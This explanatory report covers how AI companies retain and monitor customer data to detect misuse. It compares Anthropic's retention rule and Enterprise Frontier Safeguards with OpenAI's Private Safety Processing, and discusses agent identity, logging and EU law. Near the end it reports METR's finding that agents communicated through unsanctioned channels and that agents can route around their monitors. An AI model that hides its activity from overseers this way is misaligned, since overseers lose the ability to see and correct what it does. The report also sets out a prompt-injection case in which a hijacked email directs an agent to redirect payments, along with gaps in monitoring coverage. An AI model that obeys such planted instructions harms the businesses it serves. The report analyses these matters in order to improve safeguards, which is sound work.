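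Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to describe how they escalate serious risks to the police and disclose how often they do so, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. They would also have to adopt emergency measures for crises, as the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* explains. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general was disappointed that the bill does not require AI companies to report violent content to the police. The federal government told her that it plans guidelines instead. In early December the bill was still in committee, with amendments due in the new year.

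Publishing these numbers would make it easier to compare companies, but a company that reports 500 users a year to the police could be careful or careless. Readers could tell which only if the police published how many of those reports led them to someone dangerous.

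## The 2026 dispute over keeping customers' AI data

An AI company can compare a customer's requests over days or weeks only if somebody keeps a record of them. In June 2026 Anthropic decided to keep that record itself for its strongest models, and many of its business customers objected.

### The June rule

Anthropic had been working towards the change for months. On 29 March its staff sent the leadership a report on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards. On 5 May Anthropic said in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it had started a major project to change retention for some future models.

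The rule took effect on 9 June, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic designated both as covered models, its term for models capable enough to be subject to extra data-retention and access rules. It has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each. The original notice, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, required prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days, whether a customer bought the model directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) therefore lost it for these models on every platform. Three days later, on 12 June, a US export order took both models offline until 1 July.

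Many businesses had no zero data retention (ZDR) to lose, because Anthropic offers it only for its coding tool, Claude Code, and for its API, the interface through which other software uses its models. Anthropic already kept employees' conversations in the ordinary Claude chat app, even on the Enterprise plan.

A business could also limit retention to part of its work. A law firm that bought directly from Anthropic could switch retention on in one workspace, use Fable 5 there to write its own software, and keep handling client files under ZDR with an older model. On Microsoft's cloud, it would need a separate subscription to do the same. Either way, the firm couldn't use the strongest model on client files, where it may have wanted the most help.

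Anthropic justified the rule by pointing to misuse that shows up only across many requests, such as espionage by governments and data extortion, in which criminals steal a company's files and demand money for them. Pogorelec reports that in September Anthropic described an operation against about 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next.

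This argument is plausible, but the best test results support only part of it. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, monitors caught far more tasks that had been split up when they were given the whole conversation. Software that uses a model through an API usually resends the earlier conversation with each new request, so a monitor can often check the whole conversation without storing any data. Retaining data also makes it possible to connect separate conversations and accounts, which that benchmark did not test. A count of the attacks that Anthropic found only because it had kept the logs would be better evidence than individual cases.

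Under the rule, only a few reviewers could open a conversation, for example after it was flagged. Anthropic would delete everything after 30 days except data that was under investigation or that the law required it to keep. The company also said it had never trained its models on business customers' data without permission.

A flag therefore exposes a conversation to human readers, and Anthropic may also keep it longer. On any service with few dangerous users, most first-stage flags are probably false, so some of the conversations that Anthropic keeps longest will belong to innocent customers.

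For customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the data stayed in the cloud company's systems rather than Anthropic's. Eligible organisations could also add encryption keys they managed themselves and get a log of who had accessed their data, but these protections did not satisfy everyone.

### Who refused

Microsoft, which also sold the models, limited its own employees' use of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles, decided not to run its verified tests on the models. Testers have reason to worry about stored prompts, because a secret puzzle is a poor test once copies of it exist elsewhere.

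The largest group of objectors came from regulated industries. According to CX Today, banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would break privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That claim is probably too broad, since the GDPR allows companies to use suppliers to process personal data under contract.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives a more practical explanation. A company that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all of its own customers and update their contracts. It also has internal rules about how to store and audit that data. These requirements can make retention slow and expensive, though they don't make it illegal.

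Customers also objected to who would read the data. Many regulated firms must follow strict rules about who may see material such as privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and drug safety reports. They accepted that a person should check the flags, but wanted that person to be one of their own employees, who already had the training and clearance. A shorter retention period would not have solved this, because an outsider could still read a privileged document on the first day.

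Anthropic could also lose customers to rivals that monitor less strictly, while most of the people its rule protects pay it nothing.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August OpenAI announced a different approach. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) noted that some recent models had come with a retention requirement and promised a way to keep offering ZDR. But OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the underlying problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes the company's example, a set of conversations that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

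OpenAI's solution, Private Safety Processing, leaves the record with the customer and lets OpenAI's software read it. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by a consultancy that read OpenAI's implementation guide, adds details that the announcement left out. Together they describe these steps:

1. Classifiers check each request and answer individually, as they did before.
2. If a classifier refers an exchange for a closer look, or if the exchange falls into a sample, the system encrypts it and writes it to the customer's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of the records but no copies.
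3. OpenAI's software reads related records together and looks for patterns.
4. If it finds one, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity.
5. The customer investigates, using its own records. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to act against the account.

A customer can also manage its own encryption keys, so that OpenAI's key alone will not open a record. OpenAI said it was developing a second option for customers who don't want to run the storage themselves, in which OpenAI stores the records but the customer controls the keys.

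Convective points out that "zero retention" is an odd name, because the customer may now hold a month of encrypted AI conversations that it did not hold before. OpenAI promises that it keeps no copy and that its staff cannot read the content. The one exception is an image that software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review even under ZDR.

The second step may leave a gap. When every request in an attack looks harmless, the classifiers refer none of them, and the system has only the random sample to work from. Suppose the system saves one request in 20 and the software needs at least two requests from the same attack to notice a connection (both figures are invented). An attack of ten requests would have about a 9 percent chance of leaving two or more in storage, and an attack of 100 would have about a 96 percent chance. Sampling therefore works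 much better against long attacks than short ones. OpenAI could narrow the gap by having its classifiers refer anything even slightly suspicious, but the customer would then have to store more.

Appeals are also awkward. Suppose lawyers defending someone accused of hacking spend a week asking the model to explain their client's malicious software. OpenAI sees only an alert in a cyberattack category, marked severe. The firm can explain that this is legal work, but the most convincing proof is in the conversations, which contain privileged material. Customers can decide whether to share such information with OpenAI, but the firm might have to choose between its client's confidentiality and its access to the model.

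OpenAI began introducing the system to API customers in phases on 22 September. It had promised a technical white paper for that month, and its developer documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper.

The same documentation shows that OpenAI offers ZDR only conditionally. OpenAI keeps API customers' data for up to 30 days by default, and customers need its approval for ZDR. It also reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, after telling them in writing.

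One of two arrangements then applies. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted form on systems it manages, but no human reviews the content unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI may use this second arrangement if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

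The second arrangement is close to Anthropic's June rule, except that OpenAI can impose it on one customer at a time, while Anthropic applied its rule to every customer of a covered model from the start. OpenAI's approach spares most customers but leaves them less certain which terms will apply to them next year.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, thirteen days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic announced a similar design called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. That work would have taken longer than thirteen days, so OpenAI's announcement probably did not cause the change, although it may have sped it up.

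With EFS, a customer can store its prompts and answers in its own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software reads a rolling window of this traffic, which suggests that the software covers more than a sample. It looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's login details. It can also detect AI agents doing things their users never intended, such as breaking into an internal database.

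When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team collects the case from its storage or through an API and can feed it into the system it uses for other security alerts. The case does not include the prompts and answers, so the team has to look those up in its own records.

Customers can choose any combination of customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for these options, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

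Who runs the monitoring depends on where the customer buys the model. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its systems. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon therefore trusts Amazon to run the monitoring at least as much as it trusts Anthropic.

Anthropic's design differs most clearly from OpenAI's in who receives the alerts. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of each alert. Anthropic's announcement says flags go directly to the customer, whose own people "take it from there", and doesn't mention Anthropic's staff receiving a copy. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that security managers at regulated firms now have to find people to handle the alerts.

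EFS reached its first customers in late November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). It is in public beta for eligible customers who buy directly from Anthropic or through Amazon or Google, and Microsoft's platform is due to follow. Organisations can apply, but Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying does not guarantee access.

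### What remains of the June rule

News reports in September gave the impression that Anthropic had abandoned retention. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, chose a more accurate verb. Three sets of terms now exist side by side:

- By default, Anthropic still keeps prompts and answers from every covered model for at least 30 days.
- Customers who qualify for EFS can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage.
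- Until EFS is ready for them, some eligible customers can use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR.

The last of these, the exemption that made headlines, is narrow. It does not cover the Mythos models, and it is meant for a customer's own internal business applications, though some companies that build products on Claude may pass it on to their business customers. Anthropic describes it as a temporary step towards EFS and can change or withdraw it, for instance in response to misuse. The checks on individual requests continue while the exemption applies.

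For those customers, Anthropic has temporarily given up the cross-request monitoring it said in June that it needed. It may have judged that large, well-known companies were unlikely to misuse the models, so a few months without this monitoring was a tolerable risk, but it did not extend the same trust to customers in general.

EFS does not free anyone from monitoring either. The Stack notes that customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to check.

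Neither new option covers people on consumer plans. Anthropic keeps their conversations, as it did before June. OpenAI's ZDR never covered the Free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, and Private Safety Processing does not cover them either. The companies built these protections for customers with lawyers, regulators and large budgets. A person who tells a chatbot about an illness may have as much to lose from exposure as a bank, but has far less bargaining power.

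### Three ways to look for misuse

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should get clear answers about where the provider will store it, for how long, and what the provider will do with it. For business customers, it also matters who can unlock the data and who hears about an alert.

| | Provider keeps the logs | Customer keeps the logs and the provider's software reads them | Provider checks each request and keeps nothing |
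|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Anthropic's default for covered models | Private Safety Processing; EFS | Ordinary ZDR |
| Where the data sits | With Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | In the customer's cloud storage | Nowhere, once the model has answered |
| Who holds the keys | The provider; eligible customers can add their own | The customer, if it chooses to | No stored data to unlock |
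| What the software can compare | Requests across time and accounts | A window of the customer's traffic (Anthropic); referred and sampled exchanges (OpenAI) | Nothing beyond the current request |
| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations | Category and severity (OpenAI); no content (either company) | At most, a signal that a check found something |
| Who investigates | The provider's reviewers | The customer's security team | The customer, if it kept its own records |
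| Main weakness | Some customers cannot accept it | A dishonest customer investigates itself | It misses attacks spread over separate conversations |

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that in the August disagreement, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has adopted OpenAI's position and may have gone further.

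Gogia also argued that ZDR shifts the work of investigation rather than removing it. The customer's team has some advantages in that work. If an alert concerns an employee who has been probing the company's own network, the team can check whether that was her job, while a reviewer at Anthropic could only guess.

A provider's reviewers see cases from thousands of customers and may recognise a method they saw the week before, while a hospital's security team might deal with one serious alert a year. Anthropic also does not use EFS data to train its classifiers, so it may not find out which flags were wrong unless customers tell it, and its monitor may improve more slowly. The company hopes to automate much of this review work anyway. By January 2027 it aims to have a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

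Customers need a way to confirm that the monitoring software does only what the provider says it does. The software has to decrypt their conversations to read them, so preventing employees from reading them too depends on how the system is built. Gogia thought verifying such a system would be harder than building it.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses two techniques that could help. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's operator cannot look into. With remote attestation, the chip signs a statement of which program is running, so customers can check that it is the one they approved. Tetali argues that these techniques give stronger guarantees than a written policy, but lists software updates among the unsolved problems. A misuse monitor needs frequent updates because attackers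 keep changing their methods, and after each update customers are trusting a program they have not yet examined.

### When the customer is the misuser

Customer-held logs work best when the customer is a victim. Suppose a thief steals a bank's login and uses its account to plan attacks on other companies. Each request might pass an individual check, but together they look nothing like the bank's usual work. The bank wants to find out quickly, and it can cancel the stolen login within minutes. Anthropic says some of the misuse it saw in 2026 involved credentials stolen from business customers.

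The same is true when a single employee misuses the model, as long as the alert doesn't go to that employee or a friend of theirs.

The situation is different if the whole company is dishonest. Under Anthropic's default terms, a reviewer could read the flagged conversations and close the account. Under OpenAI's design, OpenAI still receives a category and a severity for each flag, which may be enough to justify suspending the customer. But the detailed evidence is in storage that the customer controls, so the customer could delete records early or withdraw the key. OpenAI's index should make missing records easy to notice, and OpenAI could treat a gap as a reason to cut off access, but the content might be gone by then.

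EFS looks weaker here. If flags go only to the customer, a criminal company would be warned that its activity looked suspicious and could change its methods. Anthropic could limit the damage by having its software suspend an account automatically, without anyone reading the content. The checks on individual requests would still stop the most obvious abuse.

Both companies presumably rely on choosing their customers carefully. Each decides who is eligible, and a major bank is unlikely to be a front for an extortion gang. In effect, customers may keep their own logs once they have shown who they are, so an identity check partly replaces reading their prompts. That check would have to be thorough, because researchers easily found firms willing to set up shell companies without asking for proper identification.

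Some customers are intermediaries. A software company that builds a product on Claude may have thousands of business users. If one of them misuses the product, the alert may go to the software company, which would have to investigate a paying client. The risk of losing access to Claude gives the company some reason to act, but it also has a reason to accept a weak excuse from a large client.

Attacks spread over several customers may be even harder to detect. A group could send one part of a task through its own small company, another through a stolen login at a hospital, and a third through a product built on the same model. If the provider holds all the logs, its software can compare them directly. If each customer's records are stored separately under separate keys, the software would need a way to compare them without revealing one customer's data to another. Comparing only the alerts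 would be easier, but it would miss the attack if no part looked suspicious enough to raise one.

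## Monitoring AI agents and the people whose data they handle

A provider's chatbot records mostly contain what customers typed and what the model replied. An agent's records are broader because the agent acts on what it reads. If a user asks an agent to change her flight, the records may also include her airline account, her calendar, the files the agent opened and messages from the colleague travelling with her.

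An agent may also run for days. One that acts every ten seconds for three days takes about 26,000 actions. A person who spent ten seconds checking each one would need 72 hours, or nine eight-hour working days. Software therefore has to do most of the monitoring, and people review what it flags.

Bengio and colleagues note that developers can monitor an AI system's hardware, inputs, internal computations and outputs, though these methods have substantial limitations. Many of an agent's inputs come from people other than the user.

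### Identifiers, live checks and logs

The three measures that Chan and colleagues assessed in 2024 collect different information and put it in different hands.

An identifier can be as simple as a line in a request to a website, stating that an AI agent sent it. It can also identify a particular agent and link to its "agent card", which might list the underlying model, its safety test results, the tools the agent can use, the goals it has been given and the person it works for. The company that runs the agent attaches the identifier, and the bank or shop that receives the request can read it. A regulator that hears an agent is running a financial scam can look up the card and ask the company to investigate or shut the agent down.

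Attaching identifiers is easier than enforcing them. A dishonest user can often strip the watermark from an image, and an agent can avoid a site's rules for software by clicking through the pages as a person would.

The company that runs an agent can monitor everything going in and out in real time, while a service the agent uses can monitor only the requests it receives. Some problems appear only across many agents. For example, if fifty sellers' agents raise prices in step, they may be colluding, even though each increase looks ordinary on its own. To detect this, a monitor has to combine data about many users, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

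Live checks also interrupt legitimate work. If a check wrongly stops one action in 1,000 and an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, its user gets two needless warnings a day and may start approving the actions without reading the warnings.

The company and the services can also keep activity logs. The company's log can cover the agent's reasoning, its memory and every tool it used, while a service such as an airline logs only the agent's dealings with it. Either log can be a brief summary or a complete record. Investigators may need to combine several logs, because a user can stop one agent and hand its memory to another, or an agent can start "sub-agents" to do parts of a task. In 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no reliable way to tell when an agent had started sub-agents.

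They also worried about their own proposals. If agents take over many of a person's activities, they write, data about the agents "might be tantamount to information about the users of those agents". Agents may even be easier to watch than people, because a single company sees everything the agents do, and that company or a government could abuse this access.

Chan and colleagues therefore want the amount of data collected to depend on the risk. A researcher who needs statistics should get only statistics, and an investigator who wants records that identify someone should have to show a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. They also suggest letting users' representatives decide how others may use the data.

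Their other worry is concentrated power. If banks and shops served only agents from certified companies, people would come under pressure to use a certified company even if it kept excessive logs or its agents worked badly in their language. This would be a form of conditional monitoring in which the bank or shop sets the condition and another company does much of the watching.

Some people will avoid these companies by running agents on rented computers. Governments could ask the providers of those computers to watch for large deployments. But a handful of providers dominate that market, and Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

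They suggest starting with voluntary standards and free tools for adding identifiers, or requiring identifiers only for risky services. The last idea looks the most practical, because a laboratory that handles pathogens has a good reason to ask whose agent is placing an order, while a recipe website doesn't.

### Proving whose agent it is

Many agents have used their owner's login, so the website can't tell the agent from the owner. Since 2025, work on agent identity has focused on delegation, in which the agent proves who it is and who authorised it.

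In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose extending the standards behind buttons like "Log in with Google" so that an agent gets its own credentials, tied to its user and limited to certain tasks. A buyer's agent might be able to read orders and send messages until Friday, but not change a supplier's bank details. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains one of those login standards, argues in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that agents should act openly on a user's behalf instead of posing as the user.

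Parts of this are already in use. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests cryptographically so that websites can check that a request came from it, and the internet company Cloudflare helps sites verify these signatures. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the environment where it runs, which makes stolen credentials useless elsewhere. Sub-agents that exist for only a few seconds are harder to handle because a permanent identity makes little sense for them, so developers are working on credentials that expire just as quickly.

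China's internet regulator has gone further in its 2026 guide on agents, which calls for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, declared abilities and compliance certificates. These entries don't describe users, but a register that also named users would create the concentration of information that worried Chan and colleagues.

Even without a register, an agent that shows the same identifier everywhere would let an airline, a pharmacy and a bank work out that they share a customer. One remedy would be to give the agent a different identifier for each service and let only the issuer link those identifiers, under rules about when it may do so. The issuer would then have to be trustworthy.

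### OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026 and opened them to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan on 2 December. They can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI also offers specialist versions to organisations, according to its *Introducing dots*.

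A dot has its own computer and works in the apps its user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set preferences for what a dot may do. It also describes a separate check before the dot acts, which is a form of real-time monitoring.

Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article from a security news site, describes what users can control, based on OpenAI's help pages. A dot can ask before it opens each new website. It is designed to ask before making a payment or booking, and the user has to take over for the most sensitive steps, such as transferring money. If the user approves a login saved in the password manager 1Password, the AI model doesn't see the password.

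However, the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. If she approves a login on Monday and the session lasts two weeks, that one approval covers every visit during those two weeks, although the other checks still apply.

An Activity view lists what the dot is doing and has done, and the user can open a task to see each step. Few of the monitoring arrangements in insurance or employment give the people they record anything as detailed. But the view doesn't cover everything the dot retains. Xcelcor reports that users currently cannot view, delete or directly edit a dot's individual memories. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops ChatGPT from sharing memories with the dot but doesn't delete what the dot already has.

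*OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that dots can also work unprompted between conversations, reviewing connected apps and running scheduled checks. A read-only limit prevents a dot from deleting a file or sending an embarrassing email during this work, but it doesn't protect the privacy of people who wrote to the user, because the dot can still read their messages.

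### A supplier writes to an employee

Suppose an employee at a furniture company lets an agent handle her inbox. A supplier emails to say a load of timber will arrive ten days late because he has been looking after his wife, who is in hospital.

The agent reads the email, opens the order in the company's system and checks how much timber is left. It drafts a reply that accepts the delay if half the load can come on time. The draft passes a separate check, the employee approves it, and the agent sends it from her account. It might also save a note that the supplier is having family trouble, so it can allow for delays next month.

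| Who is recorded | What the records may contain | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | Her instructions, corrections and approvals, and when she gave them | The agent's terms, perhaps because her employer expected her to |
| The employer | Its stock levels, and what it will accept when a delivery is late | A contract with the agent's provider, or nothing if she used a personal account |
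| The supplier | The delay, his reasons and how he negotiates | Nothing beyond sending an email to a customer |
| The supplier's wife | Her illness | Nothing, and she may not know about the email |

A fair objection is that little of this is new. The company's mail server would have stored the email anyway, and a human assistant might have read it and remembered the hospital. The supplier took that risk when he wrote to a business.

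But the agent's provider may now hold a copy as well, and if it is flagged, the provider's reviewers could read it. If the employer stores the logs itself, fewer outsiders can read them, but they still contain information about the supplier. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* warns that agents will create new datasets about people, share data at unprecedented levels and store it where those people can't reach it. The note about the supplier's family would be a small example. If the note is in a dot's memory, even the employee can't look it up and delete it.

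Her settings also affect other people. On OpenAI's personal plans, one setting controls whether the company may train its models on a dot's actions and on data from connected apps. If she leaves it on and has connected her inbox, OpenAI may presumably train on the supplier's emails too.

The same thing happens with other AI tools. OpenAI's Computer History feature, which records what someone does on their computer, stays off until the user turns it on. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* explains that the feature normally saves only the window title of a video call but can record more if the call has live captions. The user has agreed to the recording, but the other people on the call may not have.

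Monitoring can protect the supplier too. Someone who broke into his email account could hide instructions in a message for the agent to send payments to a new bank account. This is called prompt injection, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks of this type. OpenAI acknowledges that its defences reduce the risk without eliminating it. A monitor has to read the supplier's message to spot a hidden instruction, so banning software from inspecting messages without the sender's consent would make both businesses less safe.

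A better compromise is probably to inspect the message and store less of it. The log could note that the agent opened a certain email, checked the stock and sent a reply, with a pointer to the original on the company's mail server. An investigator could still find the email if the timber never arrived, but the provider wouldn't hold another copy of a family's medical news. But someone could delete the original, so a payment dispute might justify keeping a full copy for longer.

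A visible label on the agent's reply would also help, because people reading an email don't see the signatures on OpenAI's web requests, which are meant for websites. The supplier could then choose to phone next time. But unless the company told its suppliers beforehand, he would find out about the agent only after he had mentioned the hospital.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to keep logs of the AI systems they use and have people oversee them. The Act calls these organisations "deployers", a word Chan and colleagues use for the company running the agent. In the furniture example, the furniture company is the deployer under the Act.

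The duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring or for deciding who gets a loan. Developers must build these systems to record events automatically. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. They must also monitor how the systems work and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

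These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

An agent that answers emails about timber would probably not count as high-risk. If the employee asked the same agent to rank job applicants, it probably would, and the company would have to tell the applicants about it. Six months is much longer than the 30 days for which Anthropic keeps data by default. A law meant to protect applicants can therefore lead a company to keep records about them for longer, but those records make it possible to investigate a complaint of discrimination months later.

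Another part of the Act gives the supplier a little more. Since 2 August 2026, developers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This may well cover an agent that writes to suppliers, but the supplier would learn only that a machine wrote the reply, not who keeps his email.

### How far an agent resembles an employee

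An AI agent should be easier to supervise, in one respect, than the employee who might otherwise do its work. Workplace experiments found that monitoring can make people resentful and less willing to do more than the minimum. An agent has no career to protect, and a developer can train it to work just as hard when its actions are logged, so oversight need not insult or demotivate it.

An agent can also record its own actions. But *Governing AI Agents* describes current agents as black boxes, and a complete record may not show why the agent chose those actions.

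Another lesson from workplaces applies better to AI agents. Truck drivers whose hours were monitored drove faster, because the device didn't enforce speed limits. An agent trained to complete tasks can likewise find a route that its monitors don't cover, even if it feels nothing about being watched. In an August 2026 investigation, the independent evaluator METR found that agents had communicated through unsanctioned channels, so even good logs of the approved channels are not enough.

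Monitoring an AI agent differs most clearly from monitoring a worker in whose privacy is at stake. When an employer monitors a worker, the record is about the person being monitored, but a record of her agent's activity is also about her. It may show that she asked for help with a task she was supposed to know how to do, rewrote a message to her boss four times, or approved a contract eleven seconds after the agent showed it to her. A human assistant might notice some of this but would be unlikely to record it all with timestamps.

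An employer that would never install software to count keystrokes could end up with a more revealing record of its employees just by keeping its AI agents' logs. It could reduce the problem by letting security staff open the logs after an incident and barring managers from using them in appraisals. In the EU, a company that used AI to evaluate employees from those logs would probably be using a high-risk system, even if the agent that produced the logs was not one. From December 2027, the AI Act would require the company to tell employees first, but this duty to inform them doesn't require their agreement.

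## What monitoring does to the trust of ordinary users

An employee who learns that her agent's logs show how often she asks for help may keep using the agent but stop asking it anything embarrassing. Her employer would see little change in how much she uses it. Worrying, holding back and leaving are different reactions to monitoring, and each needs its own evidence, even though people call almost any bad reaction a loss of trust.

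Suppose a man wants to ask a chatbot whether he drinks too much. He might tell a pollster that he worries about privacy, then describe his drinking in full. He might also understate it, pretend to be asking for a friend, or close his account.

Surveys can measure how much people worry about monitoring, but not whether it changes their behaviour. When pollsters ask about behaviour, the answers show what people remember, or like to believe, about themselves. In a Pew Research Center (2015) survey, 17 percent of Americans who had heard of their government's surveillance programmes said they had changed how they used search engines at least "somewhat". That figure doesn't show what they stopped searching for, or whether they stopped at all.

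A company can count closed accounts, but its usage figures barely change when users stay and avoid sensitive subjects. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people send a chatbot 20,000 messages a week, including 200 on subjects they would hate anyone else to know about. If monitoring stops a quarter of those 200, total traffic falls by only 0.25 percent and no accounts close. To detect the change, a researcher has to measure messages on sensitive subjects separately, before and after people learn that they may be monitored.

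### Reading and searching after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Some described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from nine technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. The surveillance had been going on for years, but most people had not known about it. The disclosure gave researchers a chance to study whether people would then avoid lawful reading or searches because someone might be watching, which is called a chilling effect.

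*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested whether the June 2013 leaks about NSA surveillance deterred people from reading 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. Penney chose the articles using a list of terrorism-related words that the US Department of Homeland Security watches for on social media. The articles had about 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views were about 19 percent lower after the leaks than before.

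A slow decline unrelated to surveillance could produce the same difference, so Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them in June 2013. He did the same for articles he thought would not worry readers.

| Articles | Fall in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | 34% | Yes |
| The same, without the article on Hamas | 24% | Yes |
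| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |
| The 30 most privacy-sensitive on terrorism | 25–26%, depending on the method | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and similar subjects | 7–19%, depending on the method | No |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% | No |

The article on Hamas distorted the first result because its readership rose sharply during two conflicts in Gaza. With that article excluded, the terrorism articles lost 24 percent of their views, but Wikipedia as a whole lost 15 percent in the same month. Surveillance could therefore account for about 10 percentage points of the drop.

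It is less clear whether the effect lasted. Without the Hamas article, monthly views were rising by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and falling by about 26,000 a month afterwards, but with the article included, the trend did not change significantly. Excluding it seems reasonable, since the second conflict came one month before the data end, but the evidence for a lasting chill depends on that choice.

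The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that Penney's data cover only desktop computers, while readers were gradually moving to phones. That shift could make interest seem to decline when it didn't. But a gradual shift can't easily explain a sudden drop in one month, and it should have affected the comparison articles too.

The timing is another problem, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks. If so, part of the drop was a return to normal. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid these subjects if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly on the unlikely side.

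In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker tracked Google searches for 282 terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Almost 6,000 people each rated one term, including on how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government or with a friend.

After the leaks, searches for terms rated more likely than average to cause trouble with the government fell by about two points relative to other terms, on an index where the average was 13. The fall was larger in the United States (3.3 points) than elsewhere (1.9). Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell only outside the United States. Marthews and Tucker found no effect when they ran the same test on June 2012, so seasonal variation probably doesn't explain the result.

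They describe the fall as roughly 10 percent, while Penney cites 5 percent, apparently from another version of the paper. The exact size is hard to establish because the data come from Google Trends, which publishes each term's popularity relative to all searches, not the number of searches. A term's score can fall because people search more for other things. Many of the "sensitive" terms were also innocuous. The government's list includes "agriculture", and its terms were rated, on average, only 1.62 out of 5 for how likely they were to get someone in trouble with the government.

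StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described the change found in an early version of the study as small but definite, and called it "a wild exaggeration" to conclude, as some readers had, that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. Penney reports that a third study, by Sören Preibusch, used data from Microsoft's search engine Bing and found that changes in behaviour "faded quickly".

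The leaks probably made some people avoid some lawful subjects, by roughly 5 to 10 percent, but few people seem to have left Google. At the end of 2013, DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, had 0.4 percent of Google's traffic.

### What chatbot users say and what they type

These studies concern secret government surveillance. AI companies disclose at least some of their monitoring, but a conversation with a chatbot can reveal much more than a search. Someone who asks a chatbot about a disease may also describe her symptoms, her marriage and her job.

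In a representative survey of US consumers, the most common concern about the future of generative AI was risks to their data privacy, named by 51 percent (S&P Global, *Are we the data?*, 2026). Of those surveyed, 54 percent had already used generative AI.

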